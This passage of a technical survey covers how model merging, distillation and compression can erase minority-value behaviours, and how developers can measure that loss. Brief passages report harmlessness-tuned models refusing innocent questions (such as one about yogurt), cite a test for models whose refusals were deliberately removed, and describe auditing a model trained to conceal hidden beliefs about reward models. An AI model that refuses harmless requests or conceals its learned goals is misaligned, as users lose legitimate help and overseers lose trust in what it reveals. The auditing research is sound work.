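| Bone Soups: merged models trained on mixed rewards | 0.41 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |

MAESTRO also matched or beat eleven models trained separately, one for each of eleven weightings, which took 102 GPU hours to train. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the adversary, since the methods differ in other ways. A cleaner test replaced only the adversary with each of the three fixed distributions. On another set of conversations, the adversary matched or beat all three. Its advantage was modest for the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger for humour and helpfulness.

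The model seems to have learned to follow stated weights in general. The researchers trained it on harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked for different balances of humour and helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. In both cases, its behaviour covered four to five times the range of the original model's under the same instructions.

When summaries were rewarded for both quality and faithfulness to the post, MAESTRO scored −0.28 at its worst setting, slightly below rewarded soups (−0.27) and further below Bone Soups (−0.18). These two rewards barely conflict, so the adversary has little to correct. With a different reward for summary quality, the model gave nearly identical answers at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

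A setting can also match its reward model without matching the value that the reward model is meant to represent. At settings that favoured harmlessness, models trained on the second set of conversations refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another harmlessness model penalised them. If a community's reward model doesn't accurately reflect what its members want, a policy that follows the setting perfectly won't either.

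The adversary is useful for minority values because it searches for the worst-served weighting, however few people hold it. If five communities each had a reward model, the setting that puts all the weight on the fifth community would get as much training as its difficulty required. Lee and colleagues tested only general qualities of answers, with two or three objectives at a time, and still trained the policy on linear weights.

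### Reward models that learn two goals at once

MAESTRO uses a separate reward model for each objective. A developer who instead trains one reward model on several objectives can lose behaviour before policy training begins. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. They trained 54 models from three sizes each of the small language models GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the right answer in a selection of their tests.

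| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answering harmless requests that look unsafe | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary instructions, hard set | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Instructions with a misleadingly good wrong answer | 64.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |

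The joint models kept almost all of the helpful models' ability on ordinary instructions and most refusals of offensive requests, but on dangerous requests they preferred the refusal less than half the time. They also lost the harmless models' advantage at rejecting answers that only look helpful. In Lou and colleagues' merge of two policies, harmlessness dominated instead, so which goal prevails can depend on how developers combine the two.

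Tanwar and Atanasova also measured the share of test items judged correctly by at least one single-goal model that the joint model judged correctly too. This share averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures are hard to interpret, because the share would be 50% even if all three models guessed independently between two answers. The accuracies in the table are clearer evidence of interference.

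To find a cause, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons that were most active in each single-goal model. About half of the neurons in the combined set were important for both goals, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the joint models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons important for only one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

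They then replaced the activity of the shared neurons in a joint model with the activity from the helpful model or from the harmless model. A score of +1 meant both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 meant they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. This suggests that the same neurons carry incompatible signals for the two goals. The average on helpfulness tests was only −0.04, so the evidence there is weak. The models were also small, and larger ones may have more capacity to represent the goals separately.

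### Separate adapters for separate values

Developers can avoid this competition by giving each value its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a frozen model. The usual type, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of width 16 adds about 131,000 parameters to the matrix's 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

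*MAPES* (2026) trains one adapter per value. Each training example goes to a single adapter, so learning one value cannot overwrite another, and dividing the examples keeps the total amount of training the same. An example gets more weight if its two answers differ more on the adapter's own value than on the others. The input then specifies the value and a target score from 1 to 5.

*CuMA* (2026) aims to keep conflicting cultural values from collapsing into an average. It chooses adapters by the user's demographic group and can blend several of them. But a user whose views are unusual for his group may get the group's answer. If the son belongs to a community that mostly favours professional care, such a system could move him further from B.

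Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *MoEGen* that storage grows in proportion to the number of adapters, and that the model can use only adapters that already exist. They replace each stored adapter with a short code, from which a shared network generates the adapter when needed. This saves space, but it might bring back some of the interference that separate adapters avoid, because all the codes depend on one network.

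### A main model that consults community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) keeps whole models separate. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, from news outlets and from social media. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- To present the range of views, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
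- To follow a stated perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population, it works out its answer probabilities once for each comment, and the system averages them with weights such as each group's share of the population.

The last method is an arithmetic mixture, so B keeps its share. On average, it brought answers to surveys from several countries 14.9% closer to the real distribution. When a perspective was specified, ChatGPT's accuracy at judging whether a value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either rose from 53.9% to 68.7%.

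Keeping the models separate did not guarantee that their views reached the user. When main models summarised the separate models' comments, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected in the final answer, and a third of the answer's sentences had no basis in any comment. The study found no significant bias against the left, the centre or the right.

The system also takes more compute to run, since six extra models must answer every question. The researchers consider this small compared with the compute needed to run a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Matching a population also requires running the main model separately for each comment.

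Developers can add a model for a new community without retraining the rest. Adding a model of Asian culture brought answers 5.2% closer to surveys from Asian countries, and adding one of African culture brought them 6.7% closer to surveys from African countries. Neither addition worsened the fit for other communities. But someone must first notice that a community is missing and find enough of its writing to train on.

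Training one model per community can still hide disagreement within that community. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, generate several perspectives within each demographic group, without training any community models. Their answers were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to real opinion distributions than Modular Pluralism's. Weighting every group equally worked better than weighting groups by size, partly because the estimates were less accurate for the groups that size weighting favored.

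## Whether minority-value behaviours are lost first

Suppose a developer combines five component models, only one of them favours answer B, and the combined model never gives B. B may have disappeared because only one model favoured it, or because it is harder to learn, takes more words to explain or differs more from what the base model already does. An experiment can show that minority-value behaviours disappear first only if it separates these causes, and few researchers have tried to do this.

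### A claim that an experiment could refute

Let s be the support for behaviour B, the share of the component models' weight, or of the people, that favours it. Let q be the share of the combined model's answers that are B. If q equals s, B has lost nothing in the distributional sense, even if it is rare. The claim is then that, as a developer adds components or trains for longer, q/s falls earlier or further for behaviours with less support than for behaviours with more support that are equally difficult, long and distinctive.

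The formulas for the training methods predict that minority-value behaviours are lost first only in some cases. A student that matches the arithmetic mixture of confident teachers keeps q/s close to 1 at every level of support. Reinforcement learning on one shared reward, with β = 0.5 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, would produce the following results.

| Support for B (s) | B's share of the answers (q) | q/s |
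|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 6% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.12 |

With β = 1, B would keep exactly its share in all three rows, so whether minority-value behaviours are lost first can depend on the method.

Swapping which answer the majority favours would control for difficulty, length and distinctiveness. In one run, four component models favour answer A and one favours answer B, and in the other the split is reversed. If the answer with one supporter disappears both times, lack of support is the cause. If B disappears both times, the cause is something about B. The experiment would also need enough people from the minority, because estimates for finely divided groups can rest on few respondents, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

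No published experiment appears to have done this with component models that hold different values.

### Varying the share of an opinion

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It describes 11 training datasets in which one group's opinion makes up from 0% to 100% of the data, in steps of 10%, so the same opinion is sometimes the minority and sometimes the majority. The researchers trained models along five paths, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. All five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data on the questions that training covered.

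The experiment tested values and found the pattern the claim predicts. But the researchers mixed the opinions in one model's training data instead of combining several models, so the result concerns an opinion's share of the training data, not the number of models that hold it.

Longer training seems to make the loss worse. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers trained models on data that favoured a single perspective. More training steps, or a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model, made that perspective more dominant by default and made it progressively harder to steer the model towards others. The training data included no support for the alternatives, so the experiment cannot show whether a view with 10% support would disappear before one with 40%.

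Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared majority and minority groups directly, using preferences about style. Sixty simulated raters compared answers to 20 prompts. A third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The researchers fitted one reward model to all the choices, then sorted the choices into three clusters and fitted a separate reward model to each. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with each group.

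| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |

With one reward model, agreement with both minorities was below chance, as it was for the outnumbered group in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments. Separate reward models narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the majority went from best-served to worst-served.

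Group size probably did not cause the original gap. The design assigned 20 raters to each preference, and judging by the overall accuracies, the "majority" supplied only about 40% of the test comparisons. The groups also preferred answers of different lengths, ranging from 20–35 words to 60–90 words. The test used about 15 raters, and no policy was trained on the rewards.

Developers can also discard minority judgements before training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. Fine-tuning on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than fine-tuning on only the majority rating for each answer.

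This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping dissent. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so taking the majority's verdict on each answer also left the model with much less data. And a less toxic model does not necessarily represent the dissenting raters' views better.

### Differences that never reach the component models

A model meant to represent a group can also lack that group's values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used an international values survey to generate about 500,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer that reflected one respondent's views. In one prompt, a Zimbabwean asks whether caring for elderly parents may come before military service.

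The researchers trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using DPO on about 18,000 examples each. They gave each copy 900 dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and competition, and a second model scored the answers from 1 to 7. Every copy moved closer to its country's profile, and the average error fell by 15.7% to 27.7%.

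But the copies remained much more alike than the countries. Two countries differed by 0.494 points on average, while two copies differed by 0.089, or 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised this ratio to 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as post-training compressing the differences between countries. But the five copies started out identical, so the 18% measures how far training moved them apart, not how much of an existing difference it removed. The increase after a second pass suggests that part of the shortfall came from incomplete learning. The country profiles also come from a different survey, of middle managers, so the training data may not have contained exactly the same differences.

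If a developer combined these five models and kept everything they do, retention would be 100%, but the result would still contain only 18% of the variation between the countries. The experiment does not show that minorities lose more, because each country had its own model and about the same amount of data.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) provides better evidence of unequal loss. It compares how varied models' survey answers are with how varied real people's answers are in the same populations. A score of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. The table separates Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations from the rest.

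| Model | Western, rich and democratic populations | Other populations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After further training on surveys | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model had practically no gap, which opened at the first stage of post-training. For Nigeria, the aligned model kept only 11% of the variation among 660 respondents. The average error did not show this loss because it was similar for both kinds of population in most models.

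The loss depended on the base model as well as the training method. In the Qwen 3.5 9B family, the gap was at most 0.08 both before the researchers' own training and after DPO or reinforcement learning, and it disappeared after supervised fine-tuning.

Whether a base model has learned a group's views may also determine whether a developer can bring them out with a prompt. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base model guess how a group would answer a set of questions, chose the guesses that best predicted one another, and used them as examples in the prompt. On questions from international opinion surveys, the model was about as accurate with these guesses (71.7%) as with the group's real answers (71.2%).

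Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. The researchers suggest that the method works least well for populations that appear little in the pretraining data, which is plausible for Nigeria but less obviously so for Russia. Real answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions, so developers may be able to repair some of these gaps with relatively few real answers.

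### Rare cases in compressed models

Pruning removes some of a network's parameters, and quantization stores parameters less precisely. Both show which behaviours a network loses when it has less capacity, although neither combines models.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were concentrated in fewer categories than the gains.

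The affected images were often difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Human reviewers judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. Difficulty and poor labels could therefore explain much of the apparent loss of rare cases.

In a later study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Pruning 95% of the parameters raised the rate at which the classifiers mislabelled people as blond by 50% for men and 6% for women, in relative terms. The researchers conclude that compression sacrifices rare attributes to preserve overall accuracy, but these figures cover only people who are not blond. The table shows the results for blond people, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

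| Group | Share of training images | Missed before pruning | Missed after pruning | Correct recognitions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.85% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 86% |
| Blond women | 14% | 19.1% | 26.8% | 90% |

Whether the rare group lost more depends on the measure. Blond men, the rare group, lost a slightly larger share of their correct recognitions, but blond women lost more in percentage points (7.7 against 5.3).

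Tests on language models give stronger contrary evidence. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked the models about well-known and obscure subjects. On the main set of questions, the compressed models almost always kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on well-known ones.

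With 4-bit quantization, each group's retention stayed within about 5 points of the average. The gap between obscure and well-known subjects was largest under a form of pruning that removes a fixed number of parameters from every small block. Retention was 23 to 40 points above average for obscure subjects and 4 to 14 points below it for well-known ones. This pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. A model may answer few questions about obscure subjects correctly before compression, and some of those answers may be easy guesses that compression doesn't affect.

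Compression also increased some social biases and reduced others. Under one pruning method, Llama's preference for the stereotypical answer fell by 53 points in sentences about secretaries but by only 2 points overall, although the estimate for secretaries is imprecise. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that bias against individual groups changed with no clear pattern.

By contrast, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression worsened performance in languages with little training data. These results all concern facts, skills or bias. Wu and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to distillation.

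### Rare cases in distilled models

Distillation can also neglect rare cases because of how its loss is weighted. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) splits the standard loss for a classifier into a part that compares groups of classes and a part that compares the classes within each group. The standard loss multiplies the second part by the teacher's total probability for the group, so mistakes among rare classes count for little. A developer could correct this by changing the weights. Doing so improved accuracy on rare classes, and the student outperformed its teacher in nearly all cases.

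Some language-model developers save storage by recording only the teacher's most probable tokens. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that this discards the correct token whenever the teacher gives it a low probability. The son's question would probably not be affected, because an opening word with a 20% probability would normally be recorded. But a behaviour that every teacher shows only once in a thousand answers might be left out.

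*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled models mainly memorise the examples that are easiest to memorise. If minority views are expressed in less familiar language, they might disappear for this reason even if they have equal support.

Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that researchers usually report a student model's main score without measuring whether the model lost rare answers or the behaviour of small groups. The argument does not show how often such losses occur.

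Repeated training on model-written text could make the problem worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on small language communities, argues that dominant viewpoints take up a growing share of the data with each generation of models, while less common language disappears. This effect requires several generations, but most systems in this field combine their teachers in one or two rounds.

### Both views in one answer

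Counting distinct answers can exaggerate what alignment removes, because one answer may include several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, taking five answers to each. The base model's answers mostly supported one side, while the chat model's mostly presented both. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and answers to the same question became more alike.

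Lake and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check whether the chat model's answers covered the content of the base model's. On open-ended questions, the base answers whose content the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that alignment removed little useful information and mostly combined into one answer what had been spread over several. If the chat model always gave the son the case for both A and B, the share of answers that recommend B could fall to zero even though every user would read about B.

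The test was weakest for uncommon views. Five samples have only a 23% chance of including a view that the base model gives 5% of the time. GPT-4 may also have rated unusual views as unhelpful. A response can also mention B without recommending it, so the son could read one sentence about taking his mother in and then four paragraphs about choosing a care home.

A single answer can also underrepresent a minority when it summarises many opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. On a question about tariffs, every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such opinions. The Modular Pluralism study found no significant political bias in its summaries, but each community supplied one comment, so no community outnumbered another.

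### Rare behaviours that spread

A rare behaviour can also become common if training rewards it strongly enough. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained why its GPT-5 models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures in unrelated answers. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Deep Feed (2026), that personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

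Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* adds that one reward signal scored answers with these words above otherwise similar answers, and that the habit then spread beyond the personality. So a behaviour from a little-used setting can spread instead of disappearing. The 2.5% measures how often people used the setting, not its share of the training, so it doesn't show that a small share of the training was enough to cause the spread.

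This case concerns style, but the merge in which a harmless model dominated an equally weighted helpful one suggests that something similar can happen with behaviour closer to values. A minority value might therefore survive if its reward is consistent and the behaviour is easy to learn.

### Possible predictors of loss

The evidence below comes from different methods, and most of the experiments changed more than one of these factors at once.

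| Possible predictor | Evidence | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|---|
| Few holders | In *Fuse to Forget*, merging removed shortcuts that one model had and kept a shared one | learned shortcuts, not values |
| Small training weight | *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*: five training paths exaggerated the imbalance between opinions | values |
| Short answers | In Open-MOPD, the domain with 1% of the tokens retained least | skills |
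| Weak training signal | OpenAI: strongly rewarded metaphors spread from one personality setting | style, not values |
| Little presence in the starting model | Li and colleagues: reverse KL delayed behaviours the student almost never produced; Mahbub and colleagues: mixed results by country | errors in structured tasks; values |
| Difficulty | Hooker and colleagues, in 2019: pruning mostly affected images that were already hard | image recognition |

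## How the loss could be detected

The scores that developers usually publish come from grading answers one at a time, so they can stay the same while a model loses part of its range. Suppose graders score answers A and B at nine points out of ten each. A model that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time averages nine points, and so does a model that always gives A. If the graders prefer A and score B at only seven points, the average rises from 8.6 to 9 when the model stops giving B.

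*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures during which every measurement in use looks normal. It cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five test periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Some of these failures cannot be detected with the available signals, but many go unnoticed only because nobody runs a known test. A developer can catch the loss of B by counting answers, as long as the component models are still available to compare with the combined one.

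### Policies that ignore the requested weighting

The standard measures for preference-conditioned policies have a similar weakness. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (May 2026) examines four of them. Each is calculated from the policy's average scores on every objective at each of a set of weightings.

- Hypervolume is the size of the region of possible scores that at least one result matches or beats, starting from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. Higher is better.
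- Sparsity is the average squared gap between neighbouring results, added up over the objectives. Lower usually counts as better, because users then have finer choices.
- Expected utility takes the highest weighted total that any result offers at each weighting, and averages these totals.
- Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the weights with the proportions of the scores. It is 1 when they match.

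Hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility do not depend on which weighting produced which result. Suppose users can divide the weight between individual choice and family duty. One model gives result A (scoring 1 for choice and 0 for duty) when choice has more weight, and result B (scoring 0 for choice and 1 for duty) when duty does. A second model does the opposite. Both produce the same two results, so they score the same on all three measures. If every weighting is equally likely, both have an expected utility of 0.75, although the second model's users get 0.25 on average.

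The study proposes adding Spearman's rank correlation, calculated separately for each objective. The calculation ranks the weightings by how much weight they put on the objective, ranks the resulting scores, and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the score always rises with the weight, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the score always falls. In the example, the obedient model gets about 0.87 and the contrary one about −0.87.

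The researchers tested the measures on three video games. One agent received the weights as an input, while another trained on a single reward and could not respond to weights.

| Game | Hypervolume: ignores / receives weights | Expected utility: ignores / receives | Cosine similarity: ignores / receives | Rank correlation on three objectives, agent that receives weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle game | 1.33 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.69 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
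| Snake | 1.17 / 1.02 | 1.99 / 1.97 | 0.78 / 0.78 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 / 0.43 | 5.68 / 5.82 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the agent that ignored the weights reached better scores overall, so it had higher hypervolume and expected utility than the controllable agent, which received the weights as an input. These two measures therefore mix up control with general ability. The controllable agent did beat a third agent, which had trained on changing weights without receiving them as an input, on both measures in every game. Sparsity also distinguished the controllable agent in every game, but only because its score was the worst.

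The rank correlations also revealed a fault that the other measures missed. In Snake, putting more weight on one of the objectives lowered the agent's score on it. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so a developer would also need to report the size of the change. A model that raised B from 1.0% to 1.5% of its answers as the weight on family duty went from zero to its maximum could still get a perfect correlation of 1.

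### A test on contested prompts

Most combined models have no weighting to adjust. For these, a developer could look for lost behaviours in six steps:

1. Keep the component models, and the base model they started from.
2. Put many questions to the component models to find the contested prompts.
3. Sample every model repeatedly on each contested prompt, with the settings that users will get.
4. Classify the answers by what they recommend.
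5. Compare the combined model's answers with those of a routed reference.
6. Report retention for each behaviour separately, with its margin of error.

Opinion surveys and debate sites can supply questions for the second step. The developer should first check that the components hold the values they are meant to represent, since the country models in PLURAL were much more alike than the countries. Comparing the models' next-token predictions, as Tang and Yen did to find divergence tokens, could narrow down the candidate questions with little compute. The comparison itself needs fresh samples. If a developer selects a prompt because one component happened to answer B unusually often in 20 samples, the rate will probably fall in a second set of samples even if nothing has changed.

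Lake and colleagues classified answers as yes, no, both, or other. "Both" matters because a model that presents A and B together has lost less than a model that recommends only A. Answers to open questions need to be grouped by meaning. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) drew 100 answers per question from a small model and clustered those that meant the same, such as "umbrella" and "parasol".

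The routed reference also needs adjusting. Gao and colleagues could send each question to the teacher for its subject, but there is no subject teacher for the question about the ailing mother. To test whether the combined model keeps B's share of the answers, the reference can pick a component at random for each answer, with probability proportional to the component's weight. To test whether the model follows a stated perspective, the reference can use the component with that perspective.

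### How many answers the test needs

If a model gives B with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Pushing this chance below 5% requires

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

which is 299 answers when p is 1%.

Measuring a decline takes more answers than detecting a behaviour once. If the reference gives B at rate p₁ and the combined model at rate p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of answers needed from each is about

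n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| See a 20% behaviour at least once, with 95% probability | 14 |
| See a 5% behaviour at least once | 59 |
| See a 1% behaviour at least once | 299 |
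| See a 0.1% behaviour at least once | 2,995 |
| Tell 20% from 10%, with 80% power | about 200 per model |
| Tell 20% from 15% | about 900 per model |
| Tell 2% from 1% | about 2,300 per model |

Detecting a drop in a behaviour's frequency from 2% to 1% takes more than ten times as many samples as detecting a drop from 20% to 10%, so a test that uses the same number of samples for every behaviour will tend to miss losses among the rarest.

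Even a test that detects a loss can leave its size uncertain. Suppose the reference gives B in 40 of 200 answers and the combined model in 20 of 200. Retention is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 82%. Testing many behaviours also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 50 behaviours at a 5% threshold and none has changed, two or three will still appear to have changed, on average. Dividing the threshold by 50 corrects for this, but increases the number of answers needed to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 10% to about 430 per model.

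Testing five component models and the combined one on 50 prompts, with 200 answers from each model to each prompt, takes 60,000 answers. Generating them takes little compute compared with training the six models.

### What summary measures leave out

A developer may want one figure for the range of a model's answers. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

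where pᵢ is the share of answer i. Two equally common answers give N = 2, and a single answer gives N = 1. A model that splits 80/20 between A and B has an effective number of 1.65, and one that splits 98/2 has 1.10.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) apply this measure to strategies for solving mathematics problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six reinforcement learning methods and found that the token entropy in ordinary training logs did not track accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard test. Entropy can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, settles on one wording or abandons a valid strategy, and only the last narrows its range of strategies. Yu and colleagues therefore group correct solutions by strategy before counting. Every trained model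 they could assess this way had lost some of its original range.

Even when the answers are grouped, the effective number can miss changes because it does not depend on which answers the model gives. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, has a different limitation. The table shows both measures for combined models whose reference gives A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time, and never gives C, the visiting carer.

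| Combined model's shares of A / B / C | Effective number | Total variation | Retention of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 1.65 | 0 | 100% |
| 98 / 2 / 0 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 80 / 0 / 20 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 200% |

In the third row, C has completely replaced B, but the effective number hasn't changed. The last two rows have the same total variation, although one model has lost B and the other gives it twice as often. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that a model can entirely drop an answer that one in ten people choose at a total variation of only 0.1. They recommend reporting a check on uncommon answers alongside any overall distance.

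Other benchmarks measure how many views appear in an answer. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of them. OvertonBench measures how much of a set of human viewpoints a model represents, and PluralEval checks responses against opinions from real crowd discussions. Wu and Bodhwani argue that coverage needs a companion measure, validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views and a model presents three, plus two that nobody holds, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. Without validity, a model could raise its score by inventing opinions.

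A neutral tone does not show that a model covers a wide range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes earlier research in which models with better coverage on OvertonBench's measure tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

### Hidden or erased

A combined model that gives no B in 299 answers may still be able to give B in other circumstances. Yu and colleagues point out that collapse makes some answers very improbable without strictly removing them. A developer therefore needs a practical definition of "erased", and could call B erased if it is no easier to bring back in the combined model than in a model that never learned it.

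The simplest check is to ask the model for B. The developer can describe the son's family, name the value at stake or request the best case for taking his mother in. *POW* (2025) used prompts to map which political positions models would argue for. Most of the models leaned left and liberal by default and would argue for more extreme versions of those views, but not for authoritarian views. The test did not show whether they were unwilling or unable to do so, so a refusal to argue for B would not prove that the model had lost it.

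An unsuitable prompt can also make an ability seem absent. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a Qwen base model solved 12% of a set of programming problems within 128 attempts. When the prompt supplied the function names, it solved 79%, presumably because the automatic tests call functions by name. If the combined model does give B on request, the base model should be given the same request as a control. If the base model gives B just as readily, the combined model may have kept only general knowledge of the view and not the component's tendency to recommend it.

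Brief retraining can reveal traces of a component's training that prompting misses. The developer fine-tunes the combined model and the base model on the same few examples of B, then measures how quickly each starts giving B on other prompts. If the combined model learns faster, that suggests some of the component's training survived. Both models need to give B at similar rates before retraining, because in Li and colleagues' experiments, a slightly higher starting rate made students pick up an error much sooner.

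A third approach is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) identify a pattern of activity that fine-tuning changed, then add it to the base model while it writes. If the fine-tuned behaviour appears, the base model already had the capacity for it. A developer could likewise find the pattern that accompanies B in a component and add it to the combined model. If B then appears, the combined model can still turn this activity into B, but it might never produce the activity by itself.

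Internal checks work well when the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test for whether someone has deliberately removed a model's refusals. The test combines a signal from the model's activity with one from its parameters, and it caught 53 of 57 altered models. The four it missed looked like models with harmless edits.

### Comparing two models without a list of behaviours

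The test on contested prompts finds only the differences that its questions bring out. Methods called model diffing search for differences between two models without specifying the differences beforehand. None of the studies below compared a combined model with its components, but most of the methods need only a pair of models.

The simplest methods compare the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped the descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts. The method detected that one model had learned to give harmful financial advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of the test cases. It also found that this model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens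 to 68. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found an undocumented increase in the share of answers containing tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%.

But the method failed on a model trained to assume that every user is a woman, because the assumption never showed in the model's answers to these prompts. A minority value that affects advice on only one subject could go undetected for the same reason.

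Comparing probabilities can expose changes that the models' answers do not show. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose logits rose most often. They tested this on a model trained to conceal its 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as the belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate. Words like "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared near the top of the list, and the tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. Some human teams had failed to work out the same kind of model after tens of hours.

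The method's findings depended on the text used. It detected a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only with Spanish or multilingual text. To look for losses, a developer could reverse the comparison and list the tokens that a component favours more than the combined model does. If that list included words about duty or parents, that would be a reason to test B directly.

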